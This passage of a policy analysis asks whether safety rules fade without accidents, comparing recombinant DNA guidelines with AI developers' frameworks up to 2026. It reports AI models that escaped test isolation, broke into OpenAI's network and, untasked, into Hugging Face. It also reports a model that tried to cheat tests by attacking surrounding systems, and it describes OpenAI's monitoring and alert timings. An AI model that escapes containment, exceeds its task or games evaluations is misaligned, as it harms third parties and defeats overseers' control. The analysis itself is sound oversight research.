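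The rules were also relaxed only where there was reassuring evidence. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) still lists copying DNA in E. coli K-12 as exempt, but not if the DNA comes from organisms in the two highest risk groups. If regulators had relaxed the rules because they were forgetting the risks in general, they would probably have loosened the rules for dangerous germs too. In 1981 two prominent biologists, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group rejected the idea, and the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept the guidelines mandatory.

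However, the pressure to relax the guidelines came before some of the evidence. Fredrickson wrote that within six months they clearly needed revision, and the committee began redrafting them in January 1977, five months before Falmouth. The drafters had not consulted enough experts on infection, who already knew that K-12 was unlikely to cause an epidemic. They had also left out any procedure for changing the guidelines. As a result, rules that were made without an accident, and that the drafters themselves considered too strict, hardly changed for two and a half years.

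Some of the risk research may have been less neutral than it looked. Grist, an environmental magazine, quotes the transcript of a meeting where scientists planned the experiments. Participants acknowledged that testing known germs made more scientific sense but said it was the wrong direction politically, and one called it "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Grist also reports that some test animals developed tumours, although NIH presented the research as safe in 1979. The quotations are a reason to give more weight to the Falmouth workshop than to NIH's later assurances, though a few quotations cannot show that the conclusion was wrong.

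Commercial interests also pushed for weaker rules. Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, traces the rise and fall of genetic engineering controls in the United States and Britain, and in her wider research she attributes their fall mainly to politics. Considerable scientific uncertainty remained throughout, while the biotechnology industry wanted fewer restrictions. In Britain, representatives of laboratory workers' unions sat on the advisory committee, and policy differed from America's until about 1978. Worries about foreign competition then overcame the unions' reservations. The political and scientific explanations can both be partly right. Industry may have wanted weaker rules whatever the evidence, and gotten them sooner because the evidence was reassuring.

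By 1983 Talbot could cite more than ten years of experiments and millions of copied DNA molecules with no demonstrated harm. That is far more experience than a reactor fleet accumulates in a decade, and much of it would have revealed a fast-spreading infection. The record was weaker evidence against a risk of cancer, which can take decades to appear. Much of the early work also took place under containment, so the record could not show how much the containment helped.

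The case supports the prediction of early fading for the voluntary agreement but not for the guidelines. One difference was that NIH could withhold funding. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the scientists mostly worked at universities and depended on a public funder, and because the feared accident never happened. Nobody can tell from this case how long the guidelines would have lasted if the danger had been real but slow to appear.

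### How to tell learning from fading

As with the offshore rules, a rule made without an accident should be relaxed only if new information about the hazard or the safeguards justifies it, not merely because time has passed without an accident. The information may be new only to the rule-makers, if it comes from experts they failed to consult. A lack of accidents is strong evidence for relaxing a rule only after a great many similar trials, as with recombinant DNA.

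The test is easier to apply if an organisation says in advance what would lead it to relax a rule. Berg's committee did so in 1974, which is why Singer's question had an answer that others could check. Without such a statement, managers can decide to relax a rule first and find a study to support the decision afterwards. Comparing the dates of the decision and the study helps expose this, as does checking whether the change goes further than the evidence supports. For example, evidence that K-12 is harmless justifies less containment for K-12, but not for every microbe.

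Repeated loosening of a rule is weaker evidence of fading if the rule was deliberately strict at first. If a rule reflects a balanced estimate of the danger, new information should lead to tightening about as often as loosening. But the NIH guidelines started out strict because scientists knew so little, so better knowledge was likely to justify loosening them. One test of whether research led to a change is whether the organisation would have tightened the rule if the results had been bad. If it would have loosened the rule anyway, the research was not the reason.

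A company learns almost nothing about a hazard from what a rival does, but the rival's actions can change how much the company's own precautions achieve. Some AI frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival proceeds without comparable ones. But suppose two developers each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster without safeguards and a 0.5% chance with them. If one drops its safeguards, the combined risk rises from about 1% to 2.5%. If the other follows, it rises to about 4%. The second developer's safeguards still reduce the combined risk by about 1.5 percentage points, as they did before the first developer dropped its own.

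The clause makes more sense when a second release would add little harm, for example because the first has already given criminals the same dangerous help. A developer that invokes it should therefore show that its own model would add little danger. If it can show only that the rival is ahead, it is responding to competition rather than to anything it has learned about safety.

### Do comparisons with nuclear power consider durability?

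Writers who look to nuclear power for lessons about AI have concentrated on how to create safety institutions and have said little about how to keep them strong. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and groups them under early governance, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. Durability is not one of its themes, and the closest it comes is a discussion of proposals after the Second World War to place atomic technology under international control. Governments took these proposals seriously between 1944 and 1951, but support eroded as the Cold War set in. The destruction of two cities did not sustain that support, though rivalry between states explains the decline better than forgetting does.

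Work on industry bodies has a similar gap. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power about how voluntary bodies can improve safety, but its abstract does not mention whether such bodies last. RAND, a research institute, studied security rules in nuclear power, chemicals and health care and identified four foundations of a successful system: capable leadership, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. Checks and enforcement could slow fading, but RAND does not list durability as a separate foundation.

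Trout addresses the question more directly, citing an argument that self-regulation in nuclear power needs a constant threat of stricter government rules. Trout also thinks AI companies could set up an effective self-regulatory body before a disaster, but does not examine whether it would survive a long period without a disaster. Kroll and colleagues, who draw on disasters in several industries, stress that organisations must keep following procedures even when they seem unnecessary, but do not estimate how quickly that discipline decays.

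These comparisons would be more useful if they included more about nuclear power before 1979. INPO is an example of what an industry can do after a disaster, but AI developers are closer to the position of the utilities before they had one. Those utilities already shared liability for a major accident but still did not warn one another about faulty valves.

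## Have AI safety frameworks weakened, and did the incidents of 2026 reverse it?

By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their promises to pause, although none of them had experienced a disaster whose memory could fade. OpenAI loosened its framework 16 months after first publishing one, and Anthropic removed its central pause commitment after 29 months. Competition explains these changes better than fading memory does. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into another company's systems. OpenAI paused some of its training and adopted expensive new precautions well before it tightened its written rules. In November, Anthropic paused some releases.

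### What OpenAI promised in 2023 and 2025

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company would rate its models low, medium, high or critical for four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act without human direction. OpenAI would rate each model before and after adding safeguards, and could release it only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower. The framework also included a pause commitment, under which OpenAI would have to stop developing a model if safeguards could not bring its rating below critical.

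OpenAI also promised that independent auditors would check its test results, and that its internal Safety Advisory Group would call for emergency drills, ideally at least once a year. In the drills, staff would practise responding to a fast-moving danger, and the company would learn whether its plans held up against "the pressures of our business or our culture". The chief executive made the final decisions, which the board could reverse.

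OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this version on April 15, 2025. The table sets out the main changes.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Only if the risk after safeguards is medium or lower | Once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Less precise |
| Pause commitment | No further development if the risk after safeguards is critical | No further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Kept in a different form |
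| Dangers tracked | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, autonomy | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, AI that improves itself | Narrower |
| Outside checks on tests | Independent audits, at intervals OpenAI chooses | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks a model warrants them and testers are available | Weaker |
| Emergency drills | Recommended at least yearly | No longer a priority | Weaker |
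| Competitor clause | None | Yes, with conditions | Weaker |
| Evidence on safeguards | Repeat the danger tests with safeguards on | A report assessing each safeguard | Stronger |

Before using the competitor clause, OpenAI must confirm that a rival has released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection, and conclude that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. But OpenAI makes these judgements itself and needs no outside approval.

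Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI made its danger threshold for cyberattacks easier to reach, and therefore stricter, but made the one for AI that conducts its own research harder to reach. In 2023, a model could reach the critical level for cyberattacks by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in all software projects without human help. In 2025, doing so in many well-protected critical systems was enough. For AI research, the 2023 version gave the example of a model that could independently discover and confirm a way to double computing efficiency. Under the 2025 version, the model would have to be a superhuman researcher, or make progress five times faster than in 2024 for several months.

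Other additions strengthened the framework. OpenAI described safeguards against a model that acts against its developers' wishes, listed detailed security controls, and gave employees a way to report breaches of the framework. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presented the new safeguards reports as part of "defense in depth", the layered protection that Reason and Rasmussen studied in older industries.

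### Anthropic removes its pause commitment

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had introduced the idea earlier that year. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have since adopted such a framework. The spread of frameworks is a form of strengthening that comparing individual texts would not show.

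Anthropic tied its required safeguards to a series of capability levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic kept the commitment through three revisions in 2024 and 2025.

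Anthropic removed it in version 3.0 of the policy, on February 24, 2026. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years and wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

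The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap for safety work, and an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors. It also provides for published risk reports and sets out how outside reviewers will examine them, which strengthens outside checking. However, reviewers can only point out inadequate safeguards, whereas the old commitment would have required Anthropic to stop until it had fixed them.

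Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now trust no developer's promises. This distrust matters for self-regulation because companies have less reason to keep a burdensome promise if they expect their rivals to drop theirs.

Anthropic then revised the policy four more times in under five months, according to the changelog in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated July 8. That made nine versions in 34 months. Frequent revision lets a company correct mistakes quickly but makes it harder for outsiders to notice when a promise has been weakened.

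### Google DeepMind, Meta and an outside scorecard

The most systematic outside comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 safety indicators. Anthropic received the top overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+, and three companies failed. The institute found that the top four had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached red lines, and that some had made pausing depend on competitors.

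The table combines this finding with the dates of the frameworks. The index's summary gives no dates for the changes at Google DeepMind and Meta, but the index's evidence ended on June 3, 2026, so they were made no later than that.

| Developer | First framework | First clear weakening | Months | Institute's grade for the framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | April 2025 | 16 | C+ |
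| Anthropic | September 2023 | February 2026 (pause commitment) | 29 | B− |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | By June 2026 | 25 at most | C |
| Meta | February 2025 | By June 2026 | 16 at most | C− |

Google DeepMind and Meta also strengthened parts of their frameworks. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, models that act against their developers' wishes, and models used only inside the company. Meta described the threats it considers in more detail and added provisions on losing control of AI. The institute wants companies to set measurable thresholds, and neither company's thresholds satisfied it. It also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without senior executives' agreement, and recommended that Meta set up a way to audit its framework.

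The institute campaigns as well as doing research. In 2023 it organised an open letter asking developers to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, so it may notice retreats from pausing more readily than other changes. It also gives companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. One of the seven reviewers leads Encode, an advocacy group. The grades are judgements, and OpenAI's fall from a C+ in the previous edition could partly reflect rising expectations.

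However, anyone can check the finding about pause commitments against the companies' texts, and it holds for the two companies with the longest records. Anthropic dropped its original commitment. OpenAI weakened its framework but still promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

According to the Future of Life Institute, this was the fourth edition of the index since November 2024. This edition's evidence predates the July 2026 break-in, so its grades describe the frameworks as they stood before the industry had its own accident.

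### Had the companies learned something?

A developer that relaxes a rule because it has learned something should be able to point to new information about the hazard or the safeguards. One of OpenAI's changes in 2025 meets this standard. OpenAI had planned to judge its safeguards by repeating its danger tests with the safeguards switched on, but it concluded that this method was flawed and chose to assess each safeguard more closely instead.

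The other changes are harder to defend in this way. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because it did not fit a new definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other policies, which may be sensible but does not show that persuasive AI had become less dangerous. It also called continuous attempts to defeat its own safeguards a more durable approach than emergency drills. Unlike drills, those attempts do not test whether managers will make good decisions after a safeguard fails.

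OpenAI's 2023 framework included something like the learning test. Staff who proposed a change to the framework had to summarise the evidence for and against it. Under the 2025 version, proposed changes still go to the Safety Advisory Group, but staff no longer have to provide that summary. The new version also defines no role for the Preparedness team, which was previously responsible for proposing such changes and reporting on risks every month.

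OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models had not yet been capable enough to pose severe risks, but that they soon would be. It expected the danger to grow, so it was not complacent in the usual sense. It said it was relying more on automated tests partly because it now released models more often. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews, and quotes the company's head of preparedness as saying that automation struck "a good balance". Faster testing may be just as thorough, but the pressure to test faster came from more frequent releases.

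Anthropic's reasons also concern competition more than the hazard. The best case for its decision is that it learned that pausing alone may do little good. If rivals would soon build the same thing with weaker safeguards, a pause might delay the danger only briefly and leave the most careless developer in the lead. That would be a reason not to pause alone, but it would not make Anthropic's own models any safer.

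Companies may also weaken their promises to pause because the time to keep them is getting close, even if nobody has become less worried. Such a promise is easy to keep while models are far from the threshold and gets harder as they approach it. The timing fits this explanation. OpenAI said in 2025 that dangerous capabilities were near, and Anthropic's revision came a few months before the US government suspended one of its models as a threat to national security.

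The industry's public position has moved from promises by individual companies to pause on their own to support for a joint pause. The institute reports that by July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All of these offers depended on several companies and countries stopping at the same time, under terms nobody had defined. A joint agreement could be worth more than four separate promises, but none yet exists to restrain the companies.

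### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards switched off to reveal the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

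OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Yet OpenAI had warned in its framework 15 months earlier that a model able to bypass isolation or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to control every other risk. As with the valve failures before Three Mile Island, people knew about the hazard but did not take the right precaution where it was needed.

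The break-in was an accident for Hugging Face, but a near miss compared with the disasters that the frameworks address. Other developers had similar incidents. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports closer scrutiny of several companies whose models had escaped their test environments. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which the company's models broke into real systems during tests.

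According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It let each kind of work resume only after checking it. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. It put its largest planned run of this training on hold for longer.

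OpenAI also made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning and tests in which its more capable models use tools. Small detectors check the model's internal activity each time it produces a piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A model could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first flagged the concern.

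Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power OpenAI uses to run the models being monitored. The share varies widely between types of work and does not apply to all of OpenAI's computing. Because the monitoring is a large, continuing cost, it is better evidence of a change in conduct than a new statement of principles. However, managers may be tempted to cut it after a few quiet years.

Evidence about safety staff suggests weakening instead, but it is disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists. If the report is correct, OpenAI disbanded the group responsible for assessing catastrophic risks in the same month that its models escaped.

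### How OpenAI released its first Critical model

The response to the break-in soon expanded to cover another problem. OpenAI was developing Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in but was better at cyberattacks than its predecessors.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI models break into Hugging Face; OpenAI begins to restrict and pause some work |
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out that Astra is Critical for cyberattacks |
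| August 18 | OpenAI says it will revise its framework |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts the large training run it had put on hold |
| September 1 | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases Astra |
| September 28 | OpenAI publishes guidelines for justifying the safety of training runs; Reuters reports that it has shelved another model |
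| November 30 | News outlets report that Anthropic has paused general release of new advanced models |

OpenAI released its first Critical model, described in its *Safety overview* (2026), 27 days after the warning in its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had expected to revise its rules before any model became Critical. Almost four weeks after the release, it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The model therefore came out under rules that left the safeguards for Critical models to be decided later.

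Whether OpenAI kept its pause commitment depends on how strictly one reads it. The company paused some training before it had rated any model Critical, which the framework did not require. But it continued smaller-scale work on Astra while strengthening its safeguards, and the framework called for halting development of a Critical model until the company had specified safeguards for that level. OpenAI could reply that it did not confirm the rating until September and had set stricter standards by then. Because it had not published those standards in advance, outsiders could not check whether it had met them or adjusted them to fit the model.

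OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) offers evidence that the safeguards had improved. In a test based on the break-in, researchers gave models very difficult tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its normal safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59%. About one in twelve still got past this layer of protection, so OpenAI relied on further layers to catch them. It also limited access to the model's most advanced abilities. OpenAI both designed these safeguards and decided they were good enough.

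In its proposal of September 28, OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any major reinforcement learning run continues. It hopes that this will eventually amount to a safety case like those North Sea operators must prepare. The resemblance is limited so far, because British specialists outside the operator examine an offshore safety case before work can begin, while OpenAI describes its version as a goal it is working towards.

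On the same day, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety work, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended. This is stronger evidence than the training pause, because OpenAI gave up a planned product although no outsider had shown it was dangerous. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases.

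Anthropic then paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the decision in an essay. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had removed its promise to pause when safeguards fell behind, so a company can evidently show restraint without a written commitment. But the pause is narrower than the old promise, which also covered training, and because it is voluntary, Anthropic can end it at any time.

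### Accident, capability or government pressure?

OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down in August: the break-in and the evidence that Astra might be Critical. The break-in clearly prompted the restrictions on its research systems, which came immediately afterward, and the new controls, which addressed how the models had escaped. OpenAI began monitoring all of Astra's tool use on August 7, when it concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating, so that step was a response to rising capability.

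Growing model capability is probably a bigger reason than the break-in for OpenAI's plan to rewrite its framework. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to revise its rules before any model became Critical, and Astra was reaching that level whether or not another model had escaped. Axios also attributes the plan to models approaching the thresholds OpenAI had imagined years earlier. The break-in may have made the revision more urgent and more demanding. It is less clear how far the break-in explains the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The immediate cause was a poor test result, but OpenAI had demanded stronger evidence of good behaviour since the break-in and might have released the same model a year earlier.

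The government was also pressing developers before the break-in. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its public release. The Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. These orders showed that the government could take a product off the market, which gave developers a strong reason to satisfy officials before a release. They do less to explain why OpenAI tightened controls on internal research that the public never sees.

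Developers, as well as officials, have pressed for stricter government rules. In June, Amodei called for government to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, OpenAI backed compulsory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). A company that already pays for heavy monitoring has a commercial reason to want its competitors to pay for it too. This pressure could help sustain safety efforts, as the fear of new regulation did in older industries, but only if Congress remains likely to act.

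Anthropic's November pause fits all three explanations, because its models had broken into real systems, their abilities were growing quickly, and the government had already suspended one of them. Amodei emphasised the pace of development. No single case can show which reason mattered most. The most useful comparison would be with a developer that faced the same growth in capability and the same government pressure but had no accident.

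### What the law prevents

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and it can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that under this approach, companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims.

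The law makes it harder for a company to secretly weaken its framework or ignore it, but does not prevent the company from openly promising less. Anthropic removed its pause commitment less than two months after the law took effect, and published the new policy with an explanation. Legal enforcement could encourage vaguer frameworks, because a developer that makes fewer precise promises has fewer to break. However, the companies give other reasons for their changes.

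After Deepwater Horizon, the US government made the oil industry's own safety standard compulsory, so an operator could no longer avoid it by rewriting its own plan. SB 53 is closer to requiring each developer to have its own plan and follow it. Its fines are also small. The law's main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, for which a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of revenue.

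The European Union goes further. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable, and to tell the EU's AI Office when they change their frameworks. Companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but the office can challenge those criteria. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, though the Act still applies to it.

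OpenAI has separated its legal duties from its voluntary promises. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with SB 53 and the European code. The Preparedness Framework remains a separate document and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI could probably weaken those extra practices without changing what it has promised regulators. The separation is reasonable, since a company might otherwise avoid any voluntary promise that a court could enforce, but it gives OpenAI's most ambitious commitments the least legal protection.

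Laws have nonetheless made frameworks more common and more detailed. GovAI notes that the early company policies were a basis for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, so some voluntary rules have become compulsory. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Four of the five had also weakened their promises to pause. So far, the laws have done more to make companies describe their precautions than to set how strong those precautions must be.

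How much further SB 53 goes will depend on how California applies it. Singer and colleagues list decisions that remain important, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. They also argue that California needs more capacity to evaluate models independently. Without it, the state might be able to tell whether a company had followed its framework but not whether the framework was any good.

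### Why 16 months is not faster than five years

The 16 months before OpenAI first loosened the text of its framework are not directly comparable to the five years it took for a fatal accident's effect on accidents in coal mines to disappear. The five-year figure marks when that effect ended, not when precautions first weakened. Precautions at the mines probably began to slip long before five years had passed, but nobody recorded when.

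A framework's text also doesn't show how carefully a company behaves. In July 2026 OpenAI left a dangerous test unmonitored under the same framework it had used since April 2025, and it then became far more careful before changing any of the text. Madsen could compare the risk at a mine after a death with its usual risk, but advanced AI has no earlier accident rate against which to judge the frameworks, because they appeared before the dangerous models did.

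Frequent revision also makes an early weakening more likely. If each revision had a 10% chance of weakening an important promise, a policy revised eight times, like Anthropic's, would have a 57% chance of being weakened at least once. AI developers revise their rules often because their products change quickly, so they may have as many occasions to change them in a year as the nuclear power industry has in a decade.

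It is fairer to compare how long the written rules lasted before they were changed. The National Institutes of Health first relaxed its guidelines on genetic engineering after 30 months, and the US government loosened its offshore well-control rule after 37 months. Congress loosened the Dodd-Frank Act after eight years. Anthropic's pause commitment lasted about as long as the original genetic engineering rules, although those rules changed mainly because scientists had learned that the danger was smaller than they had thought. OpenAI's framework changed sooner than any of them. The three older examples were government rules, which are harder to change than a company's own policy, so the lack of a founding accident does not explain all of the difference.

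The break-in is too recent for its effect on conduct to be measured. Less than five months had passed by December 2026, and the mines in Madsen's study were still much safer than usual that long after a death. OpenAI's new monitoring could eventually supply better evidence. If the company regularly published the number of serious alerts, the amount of activity monitored and the sensitivity of its detectors, outsiders could follow the trend much as nuclear engineers follow accident precursors.
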